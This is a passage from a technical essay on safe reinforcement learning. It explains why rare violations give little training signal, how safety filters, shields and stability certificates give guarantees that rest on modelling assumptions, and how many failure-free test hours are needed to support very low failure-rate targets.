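The training runs for SB-TRPO show how quickly the unsafe episodes to learn from run out. A run of 20 million steps contains about 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, or about 111 hours at 20 seconds per episode. The algorithm updates the policy 1,000 times, once after each batch of 20 episodes (20,000 steps). The table shows how many unsafe episodes a run would contain if the policy's probability of a violation stayed constant.

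| Probability of a violation per episode | Expected unsafe episodes in the run | Batches with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 32%, as on Point Goal | 6,400 | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 200 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| $5.6 \times 10^{-10}$, equal to $10^{-7}$ per hour | 0.00001 | Practically none |
| $5.6 \times 10^{-12}$, equal to $10^{-9}$ per hour | 0.0000001 | Practically none |

At one violation in 10,000 episodes, only about two of the 1,000 updates include a violation. In those updates, the algorithm has to work out which of the 1,000 actions in the unsafe episode caused the violation, with hardly any other cases for comparison. At the rates that functional safety standards require, a run would almost certainly contain no violations. One violation would be expected in about 90,000 runs at the target of $10^{-7}$ per hour, and in about 9 million runs at $10^{-9}$.

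A batch without violations can also lead to a less safe policy. The main version of SB-TRPO estimates the effect of each policy change on cost directly from the costs in the batch. If these are all zero, the estimated effect is zero too, and the algorithm takes the step that is best for reward, which may bring the robot closer to hazards. When violations reappear, the algorithm reduces cost again. This suggests that training would settle at a violation rate high enough for some batches to contain violations, rather than continue towards zero. Wagner and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that safety stayed well below perfect on the hard tasks.

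Longer training would help only up to a point. To collect 200 unsafe episodes at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, a run would have to be 1.8 billion times as long as theirs. Methods that store and reuse old episodes, as SafeDreamer does, learn more from each violation. But the stored violations come from earlier, less capable policies, and may be quite different from the rare mistakes of a good policy.

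A trained policy may still be extremely safe. A robot may learn from thousands of early violations to keep a wide distance from every hazard, and that behavior may protect it in situations it has never encountered. But training cannot detect or correct the errors that remain, because they do not occur during training.

### Signals that do not wait for a violation

Researchers have therefore looked for signals that indicate danger before an agent acts unsafely. Each signal relies on an assumption to make up for the lack of violations in training.

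The most direct signal is distance. He et al. tried a cost for each step toward the nearest hazard, equal to how much closer the step brings the robot. This gives the robot feedback at every step, even in episodes without a violation. With this cost, PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still earned a satisfactory reward. CPO quickly reached zero violations but lost reward, since a robot with a budget of zero for this cost is never allowed to approach a hazard, even if the goal is right beside one.

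Distance also has to be measurable and reflect the danger. This is simple for painted circles, whose positions are recorded in the simulator. It is harder for a pedestrian behind a parked van, and impossible for hazards that nobody has listed.

AutoCost searches for a suitable cost function automatically. It adds the output of a neural network with 41 parameters to the ordinary cost. The search starts with 50 random versions of this network and trains both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each, so one generation takes 100 training runs. It then keeps the best tenth, varies them at random and repeats the process. AutoCost reports that policies trained with the resulting cost function had zero violations in all the test environments, including some with other robots and obstacles, and earned about as much reward as with the ordinary cost alone.

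This is a clear improvement over the same methods with the ordinary cost. But the search measures safety by the violations observed, and once more than a tenth of the candidates show none, it selects those with the highest reward. It cannot distinguish a safe candidate from one that fails once in 10,000 episodes, and if small risks earn extra reward, it may select the riskier one.

Another approach is to train a network, called a cost critic, to predict the total future cost from any state and action, with later costs counting for less. The agent can then learn that an action is dangerous before the violation happens. Zhang and colleagues require this prediction to stay below 0.1 at every step. If the robot moves predictably, this limit rules out any violation within about the next 100 steps.

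When movements are random, the limit allows more risk than it appears to. Suppose each step into the future reduces the weight of a cost by 1%. A possible violation 100 steps ahead then has a weight of 0.37, so a predicted cost of 0.1 allows a 27% chance of that violation. The prediction can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues correct their critic by subtracting its average error, which assumes that the error is nearly the same in every state. They describe this as a practical approximation. The assumption is least convincing for rare and dangerous states, because the network has seen the fewest examples of them.

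In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which each violation reduces the reward for that step and all later steps in the episode. If one violation halves the value of the rest of the episode, three violations leave an eighth of it. This strongly discourages violations without a cost budget, and in some tasks it needs no adjustable multiplier. Milosevic and colleagues state that the method gives no hard guarantee for individual actions. It strengthens the training signal from each violation, but it has no effect on a batch without any.

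Reachability values come closest to the question that matters, which is whether the agent can still avoid a violation. Let $h(s)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest hazard, that is negative inside the hazard. The reachability value of a state is the smallest margin that the agent will encounter from there on if it acts as safely as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s .$$

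Suppose a hazard is 30 centimetres directly in front of a robot that needs 50 centimetres to stop or turn away. The margin is still positive, but the reachability value is already negative because a violation has become unavoidable. Unlike distance alone, the reachability value accounts for speed and braking. FOCAL, the offline method described earlier, is based on a similar idea.

Calculating the value exactly requires a correct model of the robot and its surroundings, including the largest possible disturbance. The formula above also assumes that each action has a certain outcome. If disturbances are random, engineers must either plan for the worst case, which may leave the robot hardly any safe states, or accept some probability of a violation. If a neural network learns the value from experience instead, it will be most accurate in the states the robot visits often. A slight underestimate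 of the braking distance on a wet floor could go unnoticed through thousands of episodes on dry floors.

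## Safety filters that report zero violations

A safety filter guards against errors that remain in a policy after training by checking each action the policy proposes while the robot is running and replacing any that could lead to a violation. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on computer assistance for racing drivers, describes it as a supervisory scheme that monitors an autonomous system continuously and intervenes when necessary. Some papers report no violations in experiments with filters, even during training.

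### Keeping a way out

Like a reachability value, a filter has to account for speed and braking as well as distance. It predicts where the proposed action would take the robot and checks whether a fallback, such as full braking, could still keep the robot out of every hazard from there. If so, the filter allows the proposed action; otherwise it carries out the fallback.

Consider a robot that drives straight towards a hazard and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop, so the states from which it can still stop are

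$$\Omega = \{(x, v) : x \ge v^2/4\},$$

where $x$ is the distance to the hazard. Suppose the robot chooses an action ten times a second, and is now 40 cm from the hazard and moving at 1 m/s. Its stopping distance is 25 cm.

| Action for the next 0.1 s | Distance left | New speed | New stopping distance | Filter's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 29.5 cm | 1.1 m/s | 30.25 cm | Replace with braking |
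| Keep the same speed | 30 cm | 1.0 m/s | 25 cm | Allow |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 31 cm | 0.8 m/s | 16 cm | Allow |

If the robot accelerated, it would still be almost 30 cm from the hazard, but it would need slightly more than that to stop. A check on the next state alone would miss this.

The set $\Omega$ is an invariant safe set, meaning that it contains no violations and that every state in it has at least one action certain to keep the system in the set. Here that action is braking, which shortens the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount (9 cm in the table).

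The guarantee follows by induction. The robot starts in $\Omega$. If it is in $\Omega$ at one step, the filter allows only actions that keep it in $\Omega$ at the next. It is therefore in $\Omega$ at every step, and $\Omega$ contains no violations.

This argument holds for a run of any length. By comparison, a robot that acts 50 times a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation at each step, has about a 16% chance of at least one violation every hour. The argument also holds for any policy, so one that chose actions at random would be just as safe. The filter doesn't have to observe violations to prevent them, so it also avoids the problem of the disappearing learning signal.

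### Why a filter need not cost reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not interfere with learning or lower the reward a policy can reach, though many researchers expect filters to do both. The theorem concerns a "perfect" filter, which uses the largest possible invariant safe set. This filter always keeps the robot in the set, and it changes a proposed action only when that action would take the robot out of it.

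Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter outputs when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward that the agent can expect after action $a$. The outputs of a perfect filter are all the safe actions and no others, so

$$\max_{a}\, Q(s, \phi(s,a)) = \max_{a \text{ safe}} Q(s,a).$$

Choosing the best action through the filter therefore gives the same result as choosing the best safe action directly. The filter is effectively part of the agent's environment, so a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary problems also converges here, under the usual conditions. Developers can build the filter once and train any number of policies with it, as long as the machine and the hazards stay the same.

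The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best policy that never commits a violation. A policy that accepts some risk may earn more reward. The comparison also takes the assumed conditions as given. If engineers design for a very slippery floor, every safe policy has to keep further from hazards and loses reward because of that assumption.

A perfect filter may also not exist. If random pushes follow a bell curve, their size has no limit. A large enough push can always throw the robot into a hazard, so there is usually no invariant safe set, meaning a set of safe states that the filter can always keep the robot inside. Engineers then have to assume a maximum push size.

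### Zero violations on two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with Safety-Gymnasium's car. In their version of Goal, the car drives to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. Only the car's starting position varies, so the task is simpler than the standard one, which has random layouts. In Circle, the car earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

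Engineers can calculate the largest invariant set numerically only for machines with up to about six continuous state variables. The car's observations consist of 40 numbers on Circle and 72 on Goal. Oh and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates reachability values. They built two filters from the policy and the network.

The value-based filter allows an action when the network's estimated value is above a threshold. The researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest reward and fewest violations. Before every step, the rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action, then the fallback policy, for up to 100 steps. It allows the action only if the simulated car comes safely to a near standstill within that time.

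With five seeds per task, the rollout-based filter had zero violations on both Goal and Circle. The value-based filter had some because its network made errors, but fewer than either comparison method. CPO had the most on Goal, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that ignored cost but ended the episode at a violation, had the most on Circle. Oh and colleagues plot these totals but don't give the counts. They compared the methods after 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered one, as the theorem suggests. On Circle the rollout-based filter earned clearly more, probably because it kept the car from spending training steps on crashes into the wall.

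Five runs of each task add up to 1.25 million steps, or about seven hours at 50 steps a second. Seven hours without a violation is weak evidence about rare failures, so confidence in the filter has to come mainly from the induction argument, and therefore from what the filter needs to know:

- It needs a simulator that predicts the car's motion correctly, starting from the car's true state. In a benchmark, the world is itself a simulator, so such a model is available. A real car has no perfect copy to consult.
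- It needs a state that is safe indefinitely. Here that is standing still, because nothing else moves. The assumption would fail with Safety Gym's moving gremlins, which can run into a stationary robot, and an airliner cannot stop in mid-air.
- It needs time to simulate up to 100 steps before each real one.

The fallback policy doesn't need to be reliable everywhere. If it fails to stop the simulated car, the filter rejects the proposed action and continues with a fallback that has already passed the check. A poor fallback makes the filter more cautious and may reduce reward, but it doesn't make the system less safe. An error in the value-based filter's network, however, can directly allow an unsafe action.

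The count of zero violations also covers only the training of the driving policy. The researchers had already trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as in the Goal comparison. That training presumably included many collisions, since the network had to learn which situations lead to them. A team that trained the fallback policy on a real car would have to count those collisions.

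### A limit on probability instead of a ban

When no action is completely safe, a filter can still limit the probability of a violation. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes such a filter, called a shield, for tasks with a finite number of states and known probabilities of moving between them.

The shield first calculates $\beta(s)$, the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $s$. In practice it uses a slight overestimate, which errs on the safe side. The agent then receives an allowance $q$, the probability of a future violation that it may still accept. At the start this equals the chosen limit $p$. With each action $a$, the agent also divides its allowance among the possible next states $s'$, subject to two conditions:

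$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, q'(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

The average new allowance $q'$ may not exceed the old one, and no state's allowance may be lower than the unavoidable risk there. Suppose the allowance is 1%, and an action leads with 90% probability to a state with an unavoidable risk of 0.1% and otherwise to one with 5%. The minimum average is $0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$, so the shield permits the action. If the second risk were 20%, the minimum would be 2.09%, more than twice the allowance, and the agent could choose this action only occasionally, by mixing it at random with safer ones.

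Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prove that every policy trained behind the shield has at most probability $p$ of ever reaching an unsafe state. This bound is much closer to a failure-rate target than a cost budget is, because it limits the probability of any violation.

The experiments used limits from 0.1% to 5% per episode on six small tasks. The largest was a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 states, 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 1%. The shielded policies stayed within their limits throughout training. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also seemed to learn the constraint, but earned poor rewards on every task.

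The same mathematics would work for a limit of one in a trillion, but the guarantee can be no more accurate than the probabilities in the model. If the model underestimates the chance of a violation by one in a million at every step, the error over 1,000 steps can reach one in a thousand.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tested shields that rely on probabilities estimated from between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. A shield that treated the estimates as exact often missed its safety threshold with small and moderate samples. The robust version calculates a range for each probability and plans for the worst values in that range. It met the thresholds in the paper's tests, each with 15 episodes and three seeds, but earned less reward when samples were few.

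The robust guarantee holds with 95% confidence, so there may be up to a 5% chance that some true probability lies outside its range. Sampling also cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. An outcome with a one-in-a-million probability has only a 2% chance of appearing in 20,000 samples. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues therefore assume either that engineers already know which outcomes are possible, or that every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability. For very strict targets, the guarantee depends heavily on that assumption.

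*ProSh* (2025) is a shield that needs no explicit model, but its guarantee depends instead on how accurately a neural network predicts future cost.

### Eighty-one controllers with one certificate

Another approach is to give the policy only safe options, so that no filter has to check its choices. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, did this for a simulated four-rotor drone. They designed 81 feedback controllers that differ in how strongly they correct errors in position, speed and direction. Every tenth of a second, a trained network chooses which controller flies the drone.

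All 81 controllers share a stability certificate, a single function that measures how far the drone is from its planned path:

$$V(z) = z^{\top} P z .$$

Here $z$ is a list of 14 tracking errors and $P$ is a fixed matrix. $V$ is zero when the drone is on its path and increases with any deviation from it. Tsai and colleagues found a $P$ for which none of the controllers lets $V$ increase when it equals a certain value $\rho$. A drone that starts with $V \le \rho$ therefore keeps $V \le \rho$, whichever controllers the network selects. A separate certificate for each controller would not be enough, because switching between controllers that are each stable alone can make a system unstable.

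"Safe" here means that the tracking errors stay within set bounds. The proof assumes that the model of the drone is exact, its motors never reach their limits and its measurements arrive without delay. Under these conditions, Tsai and colleagues simulated 700 flights using a fixed controller, five trained networks and random switching. Some flights started with $V$ at 90% of its maximum, and all stayed within the certified set.

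They then ran tests that broke the assumptions, counting a flight as safe if the drone stayed at least 15 cm above the ground, within 6 m sideways and at a tilt of no more than about 60 degrees. For comparison, they trained networks to choose from a second library of controllers that were individually stable but for which the same calculation found no shared certificate. Each percentage comes from 200 flights.

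| Condition | Certified library: safe | Certified library: arrived on time | Other library: safe | Other library: arrived on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed in the proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong mass, inertia and motor strength | 100% | 22.5% | 100% | 6.5% |
| Noisy sensors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Measurements 60 ms late | 100% | 100% | 2% | 81.5% |
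| All of these together, with wind of 1.5 m/s | 100% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

The certified library stayed safe well beyond the conditions its proof covers, but this does not show that the certificate was the cause. The other library also had a wider range of settings, including more aggressive ones, and aggressive controllers tend to cope badly with delay. A single controller from the middle of the certified library was also safe in every condition, though it tracked the final position less precisely under normal conditions.

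When measurements were 100 ms late, no policy stayed safe. The certified drone had no failures in 200 flights at 60 ms, so it starts to fail at some delay between 60 and 100 ms. How often it would leave its safety limits in service therefore depends on how often delays get that long, which cannot be estimated from the certificate or the network's training.

### The risk moves to the assumptions

The same holds for filters. As long as all the assumptions behind the guarantee are true, there can be no violation, so

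$$P(\text{violation}) \le P(\text{at least one assumption fails}).$$

In the braking example, suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s and is 25 cm from the hazard, which puts it at the edge of its safe set. Small departures from the assumptions are then enough to make the filter fail.

| Assumption | Departure | Speed on entering the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The robot brakes at 2 m/s² | A wet floor reduces this to 1.5 m/s² | 0.50 m/s |
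| Nothing pushes the robot | A push adds 0.2 m/s as it starts to brake | 0.66 m/s |
| The measured distance is correct | The true distance is 5 cm shorter | 0.45 m/s |
| The brakes respond at once | They respond 60 ms late | 0.49 m/s |

A policy trained to maximize reward may well spend time at this edge, because a perfect filter lets it use the whole safe set. Engineers can add a margin. For example, if they design for braking at 1.5 m/s² and a distance error of 5 cm, the filter starts braking at about 38 cm instead of 25 cm. The first and third departures in the table then no longer cause a violation on their own, but ice or a larger sensor error still could.

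Suppose that once in 1,000 hours the floor is more slippery than the design allows, and that in one such case out of ten the robot is close enough to a hazard to commit a violation. The robot then averages one violation in 10,000 hours, or $10^{-4}$ per hour, even though the proof is correct. That rate is 1,000 times a target of $10^{-7}$ per hour.

A filter is still useful for many machines because it makes failure rates easier to estimate. Engineers can use records and physical models to estimate how often brakes weaken, floors get wet or sensors drift, instead of having to estimate how often a neural network makes a rare mistake. This advantage shrinks if a second neural network has to find the hazards in camera images. The filter cannot prevent violations caused by that network's mistakes, so engineers again have to estimate the failure rate of a trained network.

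*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves that no controller can ensure zero violations if the system's own motion is unknown and the controller observes only the present state. A very short record of recent states and actions can be enough, but only if it is partly known how the controls act, such as that steering left turns the vehicle left.

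Simplifying the machine's motion adds another assumption. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) divides the possible flight states of a hypersonic vehicle into a finite number of cells. A safety filter, called a shield, removes actions that lead to cells from which the vehicle could no longer stay within its limits. The guarantee covers movement between cells, and it applies to the vehicle only if the cells represent its continuous motion closely enough.

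Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested how well a shield works outside the conditions it was built for. Their shield controls the throttle of a simulated F-16 so that its speed ends close to a set value. It predicts the speed with a simple formula fitted to normal flights, with an error range meant to cover 70% of cases. In normal conditions, all 20 flights met the requirement with or without the shield. In the hardest test, with different aerodynamics, more noise and delay, and a stricter tolerance, 19 of 20 met it with the shield and 12 of 20 without it. The shield helped, but one failure in 20 is far from a guarantee. A failure here means missing the target speed, which is much less serious than a crash.

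### Two layers of protection and one sensor

A policy and a filter can share a failure-rate target. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and the filter fails to stop one dangerous action in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the combined rate is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour.}$$

Neither the policy nor the filter has to reach $10^{-7}$ alone, and a better policy lets the filter miss a larger share of dangerous episodes. The policy SB-TRPO trained on Point Goal had roughly 58 unsafe episodes an hour. With a policy like that, the filter could miss no more than about two dangerous episodes in a billion.

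As with the two flight computers that could lose the same power supply, a common cause spoils this multiplication. Suppose the policy and the filter use the same distance sensor. Once in 100,000 hours, dirt on the lens makes it report open floor where there is a hazard. The policy drives on, and the filter calculates that the robot has plenty of room to stop. The rate becomes

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} + 10^{-5} \approx 10^{-5} \text{ per hour,}$$

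about 100 times the target. Making the filter's calculations 100 times as reliable would hardly change this, because almost all of the risk now comes from the sensor. A second sensor would help if it failed for different reasons, but two cameras in the same fog may both miss the hazard.

In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), the monitor receives the same inputs as the component whose errors it is meant to predict. This natural design may work well for catching processing errors, but it gives little protection when the inputs are wrong.

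Failures can also coincide without a shared part. A situation that confuses the policy, such as an oddly shaped obstacle, is often harder for the filter too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied a way around this for systems with one complex channel and one so simple that it is "possibly perfect". Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, give the resulting bound:

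$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{complex channel fails}) \times P(\text{simple channel is not perfect}).$$

If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail. If the simple channel has a fault, the bound uses the worst case, in which that channel fails whenever the complex one does. The calculation therefore doesn't require the two channels to fail independently from one situation to the next.

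If the robot's policy takes one dangerous action in 1,000 hours and the target is $10^{-7}$ per hour, the bound would require 99.99% confidence that the filter contains no fault. This is conceivable for the braking rule, which takes one line of arithmetic, but much harder for a filter that runs a full physics simulator. The bound would still not cover the dirty lens, because a correct calculation gives the wrong answer if the measured distance is wrong.

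The filter's miss rate also depends on the policy it monitors. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that could trigger emergency action. They found that further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the controller safer but the car as a whole less safe. Suppose a controller causes 100 dangerous situations in a given period and the monitor catches 99. Training then removes 80 situations that the monitor would have caught and adds one that it misses. The controller now causes only 21 dangerous situations, but the monitor misses two instead of one.

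Training a policy behind a filter, as Oh and colleagues recommend, can also weaken the first layer, the policy itself. The policy receives the same reward for proposing a safe action as for proposing an unsafe one that the filter replaces with that safe action. The reward therefore doesn't train the policy to avoid danger by itself, and the policy may depend on the filter many times an hour. Developers can't assume that such a policy would propose a dangerous action only once in 1,000 hours. They would have to measure how often the filter intervenes, or change the reward to discourage interventions.

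## What a violation-free test run proves

A test without violations establishes an upper limit on a policy's failure rate, but not the rate itself. A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes completes 100 test episodes without a violation 99% of the time, so its record usually looks the same as that of a policy that never fails. A longer test without violations gives a lower limit.

### The rule of three

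Suppose a policy has a fixed probability $p$ of committing a violation in an episode, and episodes are independent, as they are when the environment draws every layout at random. The probability of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

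If a policy completes n independent test episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability per episode is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean episodes the bound is about 1%, because a policy with a higher failure probability would have less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a violation.

The next table applies the exact formula to the sizes of some tests described earlier. It assumes that every episode had no violations, which was seldom true, and that an episode lasts 20 seconds.

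| Test | Episodes | Upper bound per episode | Unsafe episodes per hour at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer, one evaluation | 10 | 26% | 47 |
| FOCAL, one trained policy | 20 | 14% | 25 |
| SB-TRPO, one seed | 50 | 5.8% | 10 |
| CRAX, one trained policy | 128 | 2.3% | 4.2 |
| SB-TRPO, five seeds together | 250 | 1.2% | 2.1 |

So a policy with no violations in CRAX's 128 evaluation episodes might still have about four unsafe episodes an hour, which is about 40 million times a target of $10^{-7}$ per hour. The policy may be far safer, but 128 episodes are too few to show it.

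### Five seeds and one robot

The last row of the table combines 50 episodes from each of five training runs, as Wagner and colleagues did for their scores. A robot runs only one of the five resulting policies. If none of the 250 episodes had a violation, the bound of 1.2% would apply to the average failure probability of the five. One policy could still fail in 5.8% of its episodes if the other four never failed. Someone who wanted to deploy one of the policies would have only its own 50 episodes as evidence.

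Researchers pool results across seeds to assess a training method. With five seeds, the sample is five training runs, no matter how many episodes each policy is tested on. If 45% of runs produced a dangerous policy, there would still be a 5% chance that all five produced safe ones.

The 50 episodes per seed are the last 50 of training. They also come from three successive versions of the policy, because SB-TRPO updates it after every 20 episodes. Testing a policy for deployment would require freezing the network and then running new episodes.

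### Failure-free hours

If a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that it runs for $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. After a failure-free run of $T$ hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about $3/T$. Showing that the rate is below a target $\lambda_0$ at that confidence level takes about $3/\lambda_0$ failure-free hours.

| Target per hour | Hours with no failure | Time on one machine | 20-second episodes | Total hours if one failure occurs |
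|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years | 54 million | 470,000 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 5.4 billion | 47 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 540 billion | 4.7 billion |

The last column comes from the probability of seeing at most one failure, $e^{-\lambda T}(1+\lambda T)$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is 4.74. One failure therefore lengthens the test by 58%, provided the developers don't change the policy. If they retrain it to remove the fault, the test has to start over, because the new policy has no test record.

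A policy's failure rate also has to be well below the target for the policy to have a good chance of passing. A policy whose failure rate exactly equals the target would pass the failure-free test only 5% of the time. One with a tenth of that failure rate would pass 74% of the time, and one would need a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the target to pass 95% of the time.

### The infeasibility argument

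Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot establish failure rates this low. The first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or $10^{-10}$ per hour. With one computer on test, the expected wait for a failure is ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With ten computers it is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 it is 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

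They also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to extrapolate from debugging. In an earlier experiment, programmers removed faults from a program one at a time. Its failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures predicts that each further repair divides the failure probability by about four, so the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But the remaining faults cause failures less and less often, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Extrapolating from a curve of falling violations during reinforcement learning has the same difficulty.

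The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system then has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be as high as 1%.

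Testers can check whether versions fail independently only by observing how often they fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together at a rate of about $10^{-10}$ per hour. If the true rate were $10^{-7}$, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failures. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

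Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no information and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t} .$$

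After 1,000 hours without a violation, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be violation-free. An observer must see a billion violation-free hours before there is an even chance that the next billion will be too.

One solution Littlewood and Strigini describe is to design the surrounding system so that it does not need such high reliability from software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers could not assume a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software, so any further reliability had to come from separate protection.

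### How much prior evidence can save

Engineers usually have some evidence before testing starts, such as a proof, a very simple design or experience with similar products. In a Bayesian calculation, this evidence can replace some of the testing.

Littlewood and Strigini found that a failure-free test can usually replace little of the prior belief needed to trust a system. In one of their examples, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. In the simplest version of their formula, the median after a failure-free test is the observer's prior median plus the length of the test. The observer would have to start with a median of 999,000 hours, so nearly all the confidence would come from the prior belief.

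A method's past successes don't justify such a strong belief either. If we start from ignorance and all of the first $n$ products were good enough, the probability that the next one will be is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For a training method that has produced five good policies in five runs, the probability that the next policy will be good is six in seven.

A belief that a component is perfect can save much more. Suppose engineers have confidence $\theta$ that a component contains no dangerous fault, and assume nothing about how often it would fail if it did contain one. After $T$ hours without a failure, the probability of a failure in the next hour is at most

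$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta} \times \frac{1}{e\,T}, \qquad e \approx 2.718 .$$

The second factor is the largest possible value of $\lambda e^{-\lambda T}$, the failure rate multiplied by the chance of surviving the test. A component that fails often would probably have failed during the test, and one that fails very rarely adds little risk. The product is largest between these extremes, at a rate of one failure per $T$ hours.

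| Prior confidence that the component is perfect | Clean hours needed for $10^{-7}$ | Clean hours needed for $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| No prior information | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 90% | 410,000 | 41 million |
| 99% | 37,000 | 3.7 million |
| 99.9% | 3,700 | 370,000 |

The first row is a third of the earlier requirement because this calculation limits the average chance of failure in the next hour, a weaker requirement than a 95% bound. In the table, 99% confidence makes the test about 270 times shorter. Ten machines could then complete the test for a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour in about five months.

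That confidence must itself be justified. It is conceivable for something as simple as the earlier braking rule, but not for a neural network that steers through random layouts, because few people would bet at 99 to 1 that the network would not err in any of them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that engineers can rarely be certain of a reliability claim and will continue to rely on expert judgment. They therefore want to treat the expert's confidence formally.

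Other specialists see more room for measurement. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

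### What fast simulation changes

Butler and Finelli based their estimates on a handful of computers running in real time. They allowed one exception, for a system that makes decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough even for their strict requirement. They thought flight control could not be sped up this way, because its programs make ten or more decisions a second and already use most of their computer's capacity.

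Modern simulators change this part of the argument because a developer can run thousands of copies of a policy at once. Tomilin and colleagues measured a peak of about a million steps a second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). In CRAX, a step of the simple Point robot represents 0.008 seconds, so at that peak rate one second of computing produces about 8,000 seconds of simulated driving.

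| Target per hour | Failure-free hours | One GPU | 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 1.6 days | 23 minutes |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 5 months | 1.6 days |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 43 years | 5 months |

Brute-force simulation can reach the middle of the range of target failure rates with one GPU, and even the strictest aviation target in a few months with a hundred, at least for a robot this simple. On the same hardware, the older Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps a second, depending on the task. Even at 20,000 steps a second, the five months in the table would become 21 years. A simulator that had to produce realistic camera images of a city would also be much slower than CRAX, so the table shows a favourable case.

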